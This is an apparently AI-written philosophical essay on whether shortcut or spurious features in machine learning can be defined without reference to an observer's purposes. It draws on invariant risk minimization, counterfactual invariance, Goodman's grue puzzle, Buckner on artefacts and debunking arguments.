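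A harder problem for an observer-free definition is who chooses the set of environments. Arjovsky and colleagues begin with all possible conditions, including hypothetical ones such as switching off the Sun. Bell and Wang point out that any correlation fails under some possible distribution, so without some limit on the set, every cue would be spurious. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore admit only "valid interventions", changes that preserve the average label given its direct causes and keep its random variation within bounds.

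In practice, researchers choose a much smaller set. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) tests the same method on text, but it creates the environments by deliberately varying the strength of the spurious correlations, so researchers had to decide which correlations were spurious before applying the method. *Causally motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels* (2021) defines shortcuts as cues whose link to the label changes under "relevant distribution shifts", so someone has to decide which shifts are relevant. *Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction* (2022) is more explicit. Its set contains every distribution that results from changing P(V | Y), the frequency of a chosen attribute V among cases with each label Y. If V is sex and Y is the disease, both clinics fall within this set. The mathematics is exact, but only after a researcher has chosen V.

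Researchers also cannot avoid the choice by testing a few environments and assuming that the result holds for the rest. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) shows that a small range of environments is generally not enough to identify predictors that are invariant across a broad class of them, though it is enough under some conditions.

### Cause and effect

Causation might determine the range without anybody choosing it. Arjovsky and colleagues state that a predictor is invariant under all valid interventions if and only if it uses only the direct causes of the label. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) likewise separates the causes of the target, which still predict it after an intervention, from non-causal shortcuts, which do not. Causal relations do not depend on anybody's purposes, so this distinction seems to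 define a shortcut without mentioning an observer.

The trouble is that diagnosis mostly works backwards, from effects to causes. Cloudy patches on an X-ray do not cause pneumonia. Arjovsky and colleagues' own example shows how much a rule that admits only causes can give up. A cause X₁ influences the label Y, which influences an effect X₂:

X₁ ← noise with variance σ²

Y ← X₁ + noise with variance σ²

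X₂ ← Y + noise with variance 1

The best predictor of Y from X₁ alone multiplies X₁ by 1 in every environment. The best predictor from X₂ alone multiplies X₂ by σ²/(σ² + ½), which is 0.95 when σ² is 10 and 0.98 when it is 20. Because this multiplier varies, *Invariant Risk Minimization* classifies the link between X₂ and Y as spurious. Yet X₂ predicts Y far more accurately in these two environments, with an average squared error just under 1 in both, compared with 10 and 20 for X₁.

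They reject X₂ because an intervention could set it to any value, say a million, and the prediction would then be absurd. Symptoms have this weakness too, since a drug can bring down a fever without curing the infection. But fever is still good evidence of infection in patients who have not taken the drug, and a rule that excludes it would exclude most of what doctors look for.

The direction of causation also depends on how people produced the labels. Arjovsky and colleagues end their paper with a dialogue in which a fictional student argues that image classification usually runs from cause to effect, because people look at a picture and then write down its label. Another student replies that an X-ray's label may come from a biopsy instead. Both situations occurred in the chest X-ray studies. Zech and colleagues took their labels from radiologists' reports, so a cloudy patch helped cause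 the label "pneumonia". The Spanish labels that DeGrave and colleagues used came from laboratory tests, so the patch and the label were both effects of the infection. A rule that admits only causes of the label would accept the patch in the first study and reject it in the second.

Two effects of a common cause can also predict each other reliably. Bell and Wang give the example of the tide and the brightness of the night, which both follow the phases of the moon. Moonlight does not cause tides, so the correlation is spurious by the statistical definition, but a model could use it to predict tides reasonably well.

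Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, propose a causal condition that leaves room for symptoms. Let Z be information that should not influence the prediction, and let X(z) be the input as it would have been if Z had taken the value z, with everything else the same. A model f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

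For example, a program that predicts a film's star rating from the text of a review should not change its answer when somebody replaces "Adam Sandler" with "Hugh Grant". If Z is the make of scanner, a pneumonia network may use cloudy patches, as long as its output would be the same if the patient had been scanned on a different make.

The condition is exact only after somebody has chosen Z. Veitch and colleagues informally describe a spurious correlation as dependence on something that "an analyst thinks shouldn't matter". Even knowing all the causes would not always settle the choice of Z. Suppose a program predicts how many readers will vote a product review helpful. Enthusiastic reviewers may write longer, more detailed reviews that really are more helpful. Books may also attract kinder reviews and more votes than shoes. A positive tone would then predict votes for both reasons, and Veitch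 and colleagues leave each analyst to judge whether either relationship is spurious for the use in question.

Testing the condition is difficult too, because nobody observes the same review written under different values of Z. Veitch and colleagues derive statistical patterns that an invariant model must show, such as predictions that are independent of Z among cases with the same label. Which pattern applies depends on whether the text causes the label or the label causes the text. Fawkes (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, shows that a model can have the required independence without being counterfactually invariant.

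### What a person would use

A definition based on human-likeness mentions the observer. The intended cue is the one a person would use for the task, and any other cue is a shortcut. This definition explains why people object to a network that recognises cows by the grass around them. Auditors can also check a network against it by asking experts which parts of an image matter.

But it excludes discoveries by definition. Before researchers isolated the tumour adipose feature, pathologists did not use it as a separate sign, so a network that relied on it would have been taking a shortcut. Once pathologists learned to recognise the feature, the same network would no longer have been taking one, even though nothing about the tumours or the patients' survival had changed. For the same reason, every retinal cue to sex would have been a shortcut until ophthalmologists learned to recognise it.

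Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that people may not want a model to follow human rules, particularly in medicine, where the aim may be to do better than doctors. Bell and Wang add that there may be no single human standard, because most psychological research has used participants from a few rich Western countries, and some findings about visual perception differ substantially elsewhere.

A more defensible version refers to the intended result rather than the intended cue. A hospital may want to know which patients have pneumonia without having a view on which pixels should indicate it. This version allows a model to discover new cues, but it amounts to naming a target and a range of use.

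### Two formulas from 2026

Li and colleagues define shortcuts by comparing two features at a time. In the task with coloured digits, assume for simplicity that shape determines the label exactly. Take all pairs of pictures that differ in colour but agree in shape, and calculate

S(colour) = E[δ(f(xᵢ), f(xⱼ)) − δ(yᵢ, yⱼ)]

Here f(x) is the model's output, y is the correct label, and δ is 1 if the two values in brackets are equal and 0 otherwise. S(shape) is the same average for pairs that differ in shape but agree in colour. Colour is a shortcut relative to shape if S(colour) is lower than S(shape), and half the difference measures the bias.

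If the model uses only colour, pairs that differ only in colour have the same label but get different outputs, so S(colour) is 0 − 1 = −1. Pairs that differ only in shape have different labels but get the same output, so S(shape) is 1 − 0 = 1. The bias is therefore 1, the maximum. A model that uses only shape scores 0 on both and has no bias.

Li and colleagues call a feature "core" if it agrees between two inputs exactly when their labels agree. They prove that if a core feature exists, any model that is right sometimes but not always has some shortcut relative to it. For example, the model's own output can be treated as a feature. Pairs with different outputs and the same label then score −1, while pairs with the same output and different labels score 1. A model that made mistakes only on blurred pictures would therefore have a shortcut, so this definition covers much more than the failures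 that usually worry people.

The formula does not mention an observer, but it needs a set of inputs to average over. In the early COVID-19 collections, each diagnosis had its own source, so two X-rays shared a source exactly when they shared a diagnosis. The source therefore meets the definition of a core feature. To exclude it, somebody has to extend the set to X-rays from other places, which again means choosing a range of use.

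*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* includes the range in its definition. It divides the input into a core part and a spurious part that meet two conditions:

- in training, the spurious part is not independent of the label given the core part;
- in deployment, the spurious part is independent of the label given the core part.

The spurious part adds information during training that the core part lacks, but adds none when people use the model. If sex helps predict the disease at the first clinic even after a doctor knows the symptoms, but adds nothing at the second, then it is a spurious feature for a model trained at the first clinic and used at the second, but not for a model trained and used only at the first.

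This definition is clear about the range but leaves out a familiar kind of shortcut. In the task of telling stars from moons, shape completely determines the label, so position adds no information once the shape is known, even in training. Position therefore fails the first condition, although the network learned it as a shortcut. The definition fits the surgical ink better, because the ink carried information that the picture of the lesion may have lacked.

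### A fact about the world, once people have asked the question

All of these definitions need a target and a range of use. Once both are fixed, whether a cue stays linked to the target across that range is a matter of fact, not opinion. People can get it wrong by missing a shortcut for years or by suspecting a cue that turns out to be reliable. Drug safety similarly depends on the dose and the patient, but it is still a matter of fact once those are specified.

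Defenders of an observer-free definition can also say that failure is only how people discover a shortcut. *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures* (2026), which concerns systems that detect fake speech, calls fragility "the observable symptom, not the definition". On its account, the underlying problem is that the cue correlates with the label only because the training data contain too few of the mechanisms that could have produced them. This fact about how the data arose would hold even if nobody tested the model on other data.

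In some tasks, the target itself determines which changes should not matter, so no observer has to decide. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* concerns models that predict which of several optimisation programs will do best on a mathematical problem. Some of these programs use only the ranking of candidate solutions, not how far apart their scores are. The researchers stretched and squeezed the scores without changing their order, so these programs behaved exactly as before. But a model that predicted the programs' performance from the scores went from explaining 85% of the variation to explaining 23%.

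The opposing case is that people supply both the target and the range of conditions, often only after something has gone wrong. Bell and Wang observe that researchers typically investigate spuriousness after a model fails on a test set. Someone who trains a network on photographs of cows is unlikely to have specified that it must recognise cows on beaches. Geirhos and colleagues say that the intended solution to a complex problem is mostly impossible to formalise. If so, there may be no definite range at the time of training, and a critic who defines one afterwards can always include the conditions in which the model failed.

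Even the example of the optimisation programs involves a choice about which problems matter. A model that used only the order of the scores explained 66% of the variation on both the original and the stretched problems, but on the original problems it did worse than the model that used the full scores. A user who will never meet a stretched problem therefore has a reason to use the full scores, although the researchers would keep only their order.

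People also have to decide how much each part of the range matters. Suppose 90% of a health service's patients attend the first clinic and 10% the second. A model that reads only sex would be right about 68% of patients, compared with 60% from calling everyone healthy. The cue is worth using if the model is judged by average accuracy. Arjovsky and colleagues instead judge a model by its worst environment, which here is the second clinic, where the model is right only half the time. Both calculations are correct, and the choice between them depends on how much the service cares about patients at the smaller clinic.

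Even when the two sides agree on all of these numbers, they disagree about cues that are stable but unwelcome, such as the mention of a minority group in a comment. On an observer-free account, the cue is not a shortcut if it keeps predicting toxicity throughout the range, though it may be unfair to use. Someone who judges by harm would still call it spurious. Part of this dispute is about whether to measure the cue's accuracy on average or separately for different kinds of comments, because a cue that works on average still fails for harmless comments that mention the group.

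They also disagree about whether some ranges are inherently more important than others. Arjovsky and colleagues point to laws of physics, which describe a falling apple and the planets with the same equations. These laws hold so widely that the choice of range hardly matters. More generally, a cue that works everywhere another does, and in other places too, is the more stable of the two whatever people want. But many medical cues cannot be ranked this way. In a clinic where most patients have taken a drug against fever, body temperature fails as a sign of infection, while a patient's sex may still carry some information. In another clinic, temperature works and sex does not. Which cue is more stable therefore depends on which clinic people choose the model for.

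## If the line depends partly on our purposes, is it arbitrary?

Once people have chosen a target and a range of use, they still have to judge from existing data whether a cue will hold across that range. The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that past data always support conflicting predictions equally well unless people favour some features over others. If that preference is arbitrary, every judgment about which cues will hold is arbitrary too.

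### Green and grue

Goodman invented the word "grue" for anything that is green before a certain time, say the start of 2100, or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far was green, and because it was examined before 2100, it was also grue. The evidence therefore fits "emeralds are green" and "emeralds are grue" equally well, but the first predicts green emeralds in 2101 and the second predicts blue ones. Finding more green emeralds before 2100 does not help us choose between them, because each one fits both.

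One objection is that "grue" is artificial because its definition mentions a date and relies on other colour words. Goodman replied that the same would be true of "green" for someone who had grown up with the words "grue" and "bleen", where "bleen" means blue before t or green after it. That person could define green as "grue before t and bleen afterwards".

Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, recounts how Goodman considered several ways of excluding grue and found that none worked. Goodman concluded that green's only advantage over grue is what he called entrenchment, meaning that people have long used green to classify things and justify predictions. As far as anyone knows, that history could have gone differently.

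Developers of classifiers face a milder version of this puzzle. In the task of telling stars from moons, a rule based on shape and a rule based on position both fit every training picture, but they disagree about a star in a new corner. The puzzle is milder because a developer can draw that picture and test the classifier on it today, whereas nobody can yet examine an emerald from 2101. But however many pictures the developer tests, some rival rules will still fit all of them.

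### Quine's reply

In 1969 the philosopher W. V. Quine offered a reason to trust the human preference for green, which is that it has worked in the past. He argued that some features strike people as natural because evolution shaped their senses to respond to features that helped their ancestors survive and reproduce.

This reply explains the preference better than it justifies it. Until t, animals that responded to grue would have behaved exactly like those that responded to green, so natural selection could not have favoured one over the other. Quine's argument relies on the assumption that what worked in the past will keep working, which is the assumption in question. Buckner therefore says it gives only a defeasible justification, one that later evidence could overturn.

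The reply also covers only the kinds of things that human ancestors had to deal with, which did not include X-rays. Quine himself expected people's inborn sense of similarity to matter less as a science developed. He thought a mature science would "slough off the muddy old notion of kind or similarity piecemeal" and keep whichever features worked best in its most successful theories.

### Features that only networks detect

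Buckner builds on this second part of Quine's view. An adversarial attack changes a network's answer but not a person's, so the features it alters are unnatural by Quine's standard. But the experiments with wrong labels suggest that some of these features predict the correct label in ordinary photographs. Quine never showed that science must avoid unnatural features, and Buckner thinks he would have welcomed them if they improved prediction and control.

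Buckner's main example is protein folding, the process by which a chain of amino acids takes on its three-dimensional shape. For years scientists predicted these shapes with models whose principles people could understand. The neural network AlphaFold beat the best of those models on 40 of 43 test proteins the first time it entered a prediction competition. Buckner speculates that such networks rely on complex patterns spread along the whole chain, and he offers this only as an analogy to the features behind adversarial examples.

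If people can never grasp such features, explanations based on them may not give anyone a sense of understanding. Buckner replies that being easy to grasp is only one virtue of an explanation. An explanation can also be precise, accurate, insensitive to background conditions and consistent with the rest of a theory, and scientists can weigh these virtues against each other.

### Between signal and noise

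A feature that predicts well may still mislead. Researchers had tended to treat non-robust features either as random noise or as real patterns in the data, but Buckner points out that they could also be artefacts, which are systematic patterns produced by the interaction between an instrument or processing method and the world. Because artefacts are systematic, they can carry information, but people who don't know their origin can easily misread them.

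The Doppler shift is a familiar case. Suppose that a train's horn sounds at a steady 440 hertz and the train passes a listener at 30 metres per second. Sound travels at about 343 metres per second, so the listener hears

440 × 343 / (343 − 30) ≈ 482 hertz as the train approaches

440 × 343 / (343 + 30) ≈ 405 hertz as it moves away

A naive listener will conclude that a passing train's horn changed pitch. Someone who knows the Doppler formula can calculate the train's speed from the two pitches, and weather forecasters use the same effect to measure how fast a storm is approaching.

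Buckner's other main example, the Gibbs overshoot, comes from signal processing. Engineers often approximate a signal by adding up smooth waves. If the signal jumps suddenly from −1 to 1, the sum shoots past 1 before it settles. Adding more waves moves this overshoot closer to the jump but never removes it. With five waves, the sum peaks at about 1.18 a twentieth of a cycle after the jump, and with 125 waves it reaches about the same peak a five-hundredth of a cycle after the jump.

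The overshoot is a reliable guide to where the signal jumps, but not to how high it goes. Buckner imagines applying the method to the electrical signal of a heart. The overshoot could help someone time the phases of each heartbeat, but an engineer who used its height to set a pacemaker's voltage could make a serious mistake.

Not every feature that people cannot see is an artefact. Many birds have four types of colour-detecting cell in their eyes, while most people have three. A patch of feathers that looks dull to a person may stand out to another bird, and a scientist who ignored this difference might never understand the species' mating display.

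### Does "artefact" depend on purpose too?

Buckner concedes that the line may depend partly on our purposes. If an artefact is an unwanted product of processing, the overshoot is an artefact for the pacemaker engineer but not for the person timing heartbeats. He gives the example of lens flares, the streaks a bright light leaves on film. Photographers usually try to avoid them, but the director J. J. Abrams wanted them in his first *Star Trek* film.

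This concession matters less if we separate a pattern's cause from whether somebody wants it. The overshoot comes from using a limited number of waves, whoever is reading the signal. Both users can agree on that and still disagree about whether to rely on it.

A definition based on origin may cover too much, because every feature in a network results from processing, and even the colours a bird sees depend on its eyes. But an independent instrument can distinguish the bird's colours from the overshoot. A device that measures wavelengths would record different light from the two patches of feathers, so the colours the bird sees correspond to a difference in the feathers. A voltmeter attached to the heart would not find the extra voltage that the overshoot seems to show.

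Buckner also suggests testing a feature by intervening on it. When he cycled through one forest in Germany, sunlight flickering through the trees regularly gave him a migraine aura, a jagged shape that spreads across the field of vision. He had these auras nowhere else, so an aura perfectly predicted that he was in that forest. But stopping the aura with medicine would not have changed the trees.

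This test is too strict to apply generally, as Buckner partly acknowledges, because it would rule out symptoms such as fever. Changing the instrument and checking whether the pattern remains is more informative. For example, a different lens changes the flare but not the lamp. Similarly, if a cue to sex in retinal images disappeared with a different make of camera, it would probably be an artefact of the first camera.

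### Sorting the features

Buckner proposes that researchers develop a taxonomy of the features that networks learn. They would first separate predictive features from unpredictive ones, then divide the predictive ones by whether people can understand them, then divide those people cannot understand into artefacts and patterns in the data. They would also find out which data and network designs produce each type.

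Early image-generating networks left artefacts in their pictures in the form of faint checkerboard patterns. Researchers traced these to an interaction between the data and the step size with which the network built up the picture, and could then predict and reduce them.

Buckner starts the taxonomy with Goh's two examples of useful, non-robust features. An "ensemble" combines many features that are almost useless individually but predict well together, like the average over thousands of pixels in the cue B example. Buckner thinks a mature science might keep ensembles, though he describes the combined feature as robust, whereas Goh offered it as an example of a non-robust one. A "containment" mixes a predictive feature with an unrelated quantity, and is the example Goh used against the definition of Ilyas and colleagues. Buckner compares containments to grue and would treat them as unwanted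 artefacts, since a better feature can always replace them.

The comparison with grue is only partly right. Dropping the useless part of a containment leaves a feature that predicts at least as well and is harder to attack, so anyone who wants to predict the label has a reason to prefer it. Grue has no such disadvantage, since it makes the same predictions as green until time t. Containments are therefore the easier problem, because researchers can show that another feature is better without appealing to human habits.

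### What agreement between networks shows

Buckner also proposes triangulation, which he takes from sociology. Sociologists often have no fully reliable method, so they ask the same question in several ways and trust an answer more if it keeps recurring. Researchers could likewise train many kinds of network on the same data and be less suspicious of a feature that appears in all of them.

This works only if the methods would make different mistakes. Suppose each of five networks has a 10% chance of picking up an artefact. If the chances are independent, all five will pick it up about once in 100,000 attempts. If the artefact comes from the dataset they share, they may all pick it up 10% of the time, in which case their agreement adds nothing to what one network showed.

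Buijsman, in *Causal scientific explanations from Machine Learning*, describes researchers who used neural networks to infer which variables in a dataset influenced which others. They ran the method 100 times on the same data. It found one true causal link in 54 runs but reversed its direction in 35. In 95 runs, it found a link that did not exist. Anyone who judged links by how many runs agreed on them would have trusted the false link far more than the true one.

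Buckner recognises part of this difficulty, noting that researchers won't know what to vary until they know which design choices produce which features. But his proposal keeps the data fixed, so it cannot expose an artefact of the data. A hundred networks trained on the early COVID-19 collections could all have learned to use the markers in the corners.

Agreement between methods is strong evidence only against explanations that vary with the method. Li and colleagues therefore learned more by comparing labelled and unlabelled training than they would have by retraining one design from new random starting points. The evidence on sex and the retina is better still in this respect, because the studies from different countries used different datasets, although their models may not all have used the same cue.

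### Patterns that exist whether or not anyone sees them

A feature can be real even if only some observers can detect it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1991) explains how in *Real Patterns*, using a picture of 900 dots, each black or white. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. If the dots form regular black bars with a few mistakes, sending a short rule and a list of the exceptions takes fewer bits. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot version, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

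The amount saved depends on the noise. If 1% of the dots are the wrong colour, an efficient code needs about 73 bits for the exceptions. If a quarter are wrong, it needs about 730, which is still a saving, so a pattern is still there. If half are wrong, nothing is saved. These figures don't depend on anyone's eyesight. Dennett observes that the same dots, rewritten as a string of letters and digits, would look random to most people even though the pattern would still be there.

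By this standard, the sex cue in the retina is probably real. If men and women are equally common, telling somebody one person's sex takes one bit. If the receiver has the photograph and a network that is right 86.5% of the time, as Korot and colleagues' was on held-out photographs, an efficient code needs only about 0.57 bits per person on average. (The sender also has to transmit the network once, so the saving counts only over a large enough population.)

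But the traces of a hospital in Zech and colleagues' X-rays pass the same test, because they also shorten the message needed to send the labels. Dennett's standard separates patterns from noise, and a shortcut is a pattern in the training data. A feature can therefore be real in this sense without being useful elsewhere.

Dennett also thinks the same data can contain more than one real pattern. He imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on what comes next in a series. Jones uses a simple rule and accepts many errors, while Brown uses a complicated rule that is wrong only 5% of the time. Both make money. Brown claims his pattern is more real, but Dennett thinks there may be no fact about which of them has found the true pattern. He thinks the choice can depend on how much effort each is willing to make and how much money mistakes lose.

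The line can depend partly on our purposes without every pattern being as good as any other. Astrologers also claim to see patterns in events, but as Dennett puts it, nobody has got rich by betting on them, "only by selling the patterns to others". The outcomes themselves don't depend on our purposes either. If two equally accurate networks disagree about whether a patient has pneumonia, one of them is wrong about that patient, even though there may be no fact about which has found the better pattern overall.

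Millhouse (2021) proposes a stricter standard, based on how hard it is to interpret a physical system faithfully as having a given pattern. If the pattern is clearly present, a short computer program can do the interpreting. This standard would give less credit to strained readings of the data, but a program's length depends partly on the language it is written in. In a language with short words for grue and bleen, "all emeralds are grue" is as short as "all emeralds are green".

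### Evidence about the target

An accurate prediction can still leave people ignorant about the thing it predicts. Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, attributes this mainly to "link uncertainty", a lack of scientific evidence connecting a model to the phenomenon it is supposed to capture. She compares three networks that are about equally opaque.

| What the network predicts | Evidence connecting it to the target |
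|---|---|
| Melanoma, from pictures of skin | Extensive, since doctors already know that a mole's appearance indicates cancer |
| 78 medical problems, from patients' records | Partial, since the network seems to track doctors' decisions to order tests as well as disease |
| Sexual orientation, from dating photographs | Very weak for the biological theory that the researchers wanted to support |

Given five photographs of each person, the last network could tell which of two men was gay 91% of the time, and which of two women was gay 83% of the time. The researchers took this as support for a theory that prenatal hormones influence both sexual orientation and the shape of the face. But the network also responded to grooming and to how people pose for dating sites, which those hormones would not explain. This accuracy may well show that dating photographs contain clues to how people describe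 their orientation, while showing very little about what causes orientation.

Sullivan's account explains why the same network can be good evidence for one claim and poor evidence for another. It is less convincing about the melanoma network, because knowing that moles reveal cancer does not show that a particular network looks at the mole. The same medical knowledge would apply equally to a network that had learned to detect surgical ink. Sullivan expects saliency maps to catch such cases, but they often miss them. Buijsman agrees with critics who doubt that outside evidence is enough without a better understanding of the model itself.

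### Many mechanisms for the same data

McCormick (2026) generalizes the problem in *Position*, a paper on machine learning in science. Scientists rarely observe the causes they care about, only measurements that those causes influence. Several incompatible mechanisms can produce the same measurements, so a model that predicts the measurements perfectly may reveal nothing about which mechanism produced them.

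In the nineteenth century, for example, many doctors believed that bad air caused epidemics. Foul smells, damp and sewage did predict disease, and cleaning up cities often improved health. Germ theory fitted the same facts, because germs also spread where there was sewage. Researchers could separate the two explanations only with a different kind of evidence, such as comparisons of households with different water supplies and experiments with isolated microbes.

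McCormick illustrates the point with Gregor Mendel's peas. When Mendel crossed hybrid plants with each other, round yellow, round green, wrinkled yellow and wrinkled green peas appeared in a ratio of about 9:3:3:1. His theory of inheritance explains this ratio. So does a deliberately silly theory in which every pea is round with probability 3/4 and yellow with probability 3/4, whatever its parents were, since

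3/4 × 3/4 = 9/16, 3/4 × 1/4 = 3/16, and 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16

For a hybrid crossed with a wrinkled green plant, Mendel's theory predicts equal numbers of all four types, but the silly theory still predicts 9:3:3:1.

McCormick trained 60 small networks, identical except for their random settings, on simulated data from the first kind of cross, and used them to make predictions about the second. He measured how far each network's four predicted probabilities were from the average of all the networks. Among those with nearly the best test scores, the mean distance was 0.095. When he added data from other crosses and labelled each cross, it fell to 0.029. Some of this improvement is unsurprising, because the new data included the second cross. But that supports his advice to collect data on which the rival explanations make different predictions.

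He also proves that if two mechanisms produce exactly the same data but imply different answers to a question, any method that uses only those data will be wrong at least half the time for one of the two mechanisms. Preferring the simpler mechanism does not avoid this limit, because it adds an assumption that does not come from the data. The same limit applies to predicting race from ordinary hospital X-rays, which may not show whether a signal comes from the body or the equipment.

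McCormick's problem is easier than Goodman's because researchers can often find a cross, a hospital or a camera for which two explanations make different predictions. Green and grue differ only in the future, which nobody can observe yet.

### Which dependence on the observer threatens objectivity?

Choosing a question does not make the answer subjective. A claim is not arbitrary if people with different purposes would all accept it once the target and range are stated.

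The limits of the senses are harmless for a similar reason. People cannot see what a four-coned bird sees, but they can measure the light. The stakes can also influence a decision without changing the facts. Sullivan argues in *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models* that researchers should demand stronger external validation when mistakes would be more serious. A screening programme may therefore reject a cue that a research team accepts, even though both interpret the same results in the same way.

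The danger is greater when people choose the range after seeing the results. A developer can exclude every hospital where the model failed, and a critic can keep adding conditions until the model fails. Either way, no result could have counted against their view. Stating the target and range before testing prevents this. Delavari and colleagues did something similar when they wrote down their predictions about the retina before checking them on new photographs.

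Judgements also become less objective when people treat their own reactions as evidence about a feature's origin. They may call a cue an artefact because it looks strange, or a discovery because it looks anatomical, without testing it. Relying on agreement among networks trained on the same dataset is a similar mistake, because they may all have learned the same flaw in the data.

Goodman's puzzle remains even after these precautions, because no test can eliminate every rival prediction about the future. But it applies as much to green emeralds and every law of physics as to the features inside a neural network, so it gives no special reason to distrust features that people cannot see. People have relied on colour and shape in countless situations, however, whereas a feature that a network found last year may have worked in only a few datasets. This shorter track record is a good reason to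 test the feature on new patients and equipment before relying on it, as doctors would with any newly proposed sign of disease.

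## When should learning how a model reached its answer undermine the answer?

People sometimes learn which cue a network used only after they have started relying on its answers, and must then decide whether they should still believe them. Philosophers have studied the same question about human beliefs. A debunking argument is an argument that a belief loses support because of how it was formed, whether or not it is true.

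*Debunking arguments* (Korman, 2019) describes a reader who believes a book's account of events on a distant planet, then learns that its author wrote it as fiction and knew nothing about any such planet. The reader should stop believing the book but has not learned that the events never happened, because the book could be right about all of them by chance.

### Rebutting and undercutting

The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two ways new information can defeat the justification for a belief. Suppose an X-ray report indicates that a patient has pneumonia. A reliable laboratory test that finds no infection is a rebutting defeater, because it is a reason to think the patient does not have pneumonia. News that a technician swapped two patients' X-rays is an undercutting defeater, because the report no longer supports the diagnosis, though the patient may still have pneumonia. Pollock defined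 an undercutting defeater as a reason to doubt that the evidence would exist only if the conclusion were true (quoted in Clarke-Doane and Baras, *Modal Security*, 2019).

An answer can be correct without being good evidence, as in the stopped-clock example that Bertrand Russell made famous. If a clock stopped at three and somebody happens to look at it at three, it shows the right time. But it would have shown three at any other hour, so it is no evidence of the time. A person who learns that the clock has stopped should go back to whatever they believed before looking, even though the belief they give up is true.

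The best-known debunking arguments concern morality. Sharon Street (2006) and Richard Joyce argued that evolution gave people many of their moral beliefs because those beliefs helped their ancestors reproduce. Parents who believed that they ought to feed their children were more likely to have surviving children, and this explains the belief whether or not it is true. The argument mainly threatens moral realism, the view that moral facts exist independently of what anyone thinks.

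Korman finds the same two premises in debunking arguments about colour, mathematics, religion and much else. The explanatory premise is that the facts do not help explain people's beliefs about them. The epistemic premise is that people who learn this should give up those beliefs. To debunk a diagnostic network's output in this way, someone would have to show that the disease plays no suitable part in producing the output, and that this makes the output worthless as evidence.

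Chance or irrelevant influences on a belief do not always undermine it. Korman and Locke (2020), in *Against Minimalist Responses to Moral Debunking Arguments*, adapt an example from Roger White (2010) in which someone opens a reputable encyclopedia at random and reads that David Hume was born in 1711. Luck determined which page the person read, but the page is still good evidence. Katia Vavova (2018) similarly argues that learning of an irrelevant influence should lower people's confidence only to the extent that it gives them good independent reason to think they are mistaken. A network's random starting values also influence which cues it learns. This is a reason to test the finished network, but it does not count against a network that has passed suitable tests.

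### Why a complete explanation cannot debunk by itself

The reading on a working thermometer has a complete physical explanation. Heat makes the liquid expand, the narrow tube forces it upwards, and the manufacturer has printed numbers beside the tube. Learning this doesn't make people trust the thermometer less, because the temperature is part of the explanation. The reading on a thermometer jammed at 20 degrees has an equally complete explanation, but the current temperature plays no part in it.

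Páez's *Axe the X in XAI* discusses a proposal to explain a neural image classifier's output by listing every connection weight, the input values and the rule that picks the most probable class. Páez denies that this is a scientific explanation, partly because nobody can make sense of the weights in terms of the original features. Even if it were one, such a list exists for every output, right or wrong, so its existence cannot show which outputs to distrust.

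A full explanation of a model's answer may not refer to the fact the answer is about, even if that fact helped cause the answer. The philosopher David Chalmers discusses a similar worry about consciousness, that a science of the brain might explain why people believe they are conscious without referring to consciousness. A list of weights and pixel values does not include pneumonia, but the disease may have caused some of those pixel values, just as the temperature caused the height of the liquid in a thermometer.

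Watson (2022), in *Conceptual challenges for interpretable machine learning*, distinguishes explaining a model from explaining the process that generated its data. Undermining a model's diagnosis usually requires both explanations. Tests on the model can show that it responds to a metal token in the corner of an X-ray, but only information about the hospital can show whether the token is related to the patient's illness.

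### Three conditions

Philosophers disagree about what an explanation has to reveal before it undermines a belief. They have proposed three main conditions that a belief might fail:

- Sensitivity: if the fact were otherwise, the person would not still hold the belief.
- Safety: the person could not easily have been wrong about the question.
- Explanatory connection: the fact helps to explain the belief, or the belief helps to explain the fact.

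A belief based on the stopped clock fails all three. The person would have believed it was three o'clock even if it had been four, and could easily have looked at another time and been wrong. The actual time also does not explain why the person believes it is three.

Sensitivity and safety both depend on the method that produced the belief. Clarke-Doane and Baras retell Robert Nozick's example of a grandmother who sees that her grandson is healthy. If he were ill, the family would keep him away and tell her he was well, and she would still believe it. This does not make her eyesight a poor guide to his health, because we should judge it by what she would have believed if he had been ill and she had still looked at him.

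Even with this correction, insensitivity alone does not undermine a belief. Korman and Locke use an example from Jonathan Vogel in which someone knows that Omar has new shoes and infers that she is not mistaken about this. If she were mistaken, she would still think she wasn't, so the inferred belief is insensitive. But she has checked the shoes and has no reason to give up that belief.

Clarke-Doane and Baras defend Modal Security, which in its basic form is the principle that evidence undermines a belief only if it gives some reason to doubt that the belief is sensitive or safe. They argue that the evolutionary account of morality gives no such reason. Most realists hold that basic moral truths could not have been different, and if evolution made certain moral beliefs almost inevitable, people could not easily have believed otherwise.

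Clarke-Doane and Baras discuss a case that resembles a faulty diagnostic model. Jan asks a computer which numbers are prime, then learns that it was stuck on "prime" for the last ten answers. By luck, all ten numbers were prime. Those numbers are necessarily prime, and the stuck machine could not easily have given a different answer, yet Jan should clearly stop relying on it. Clarke-Doane and Baras reply that safety also depends on how the machine would answer similar questions. Jan could easily have entered a number that was not prime, and the machine would have called it prime.

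Korman and Locke think that learning that a belief has no explanatory connection to the facts undermines it directly, even if the belief is safe. In their example, Martians tell Jack that protons cause certain streaks in a cloud chamber, a device that makes the paths of particles visible. He later learns that the Martians have never studied physics and chose the answer because they like the sound of the word "proton". A law of Martian psychology makes them like it, so they could not easily have told him anything else. Since laws of nature determine what causes the streaks, Jack can reason that his belief is safe if it is true, but he should still abandon it.

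Defenders of Modal Security can answer by describing Jack's method more broadly. Trusting people who choose answers by their sound would lead to many false beliefs about other particles, so the method is unsafe. But nobody has settled how broadly to describe a method. Clarke-Doane and Baras acknowledge that any belief is unsafe under some description of its method, and that any true belief is safe under another.

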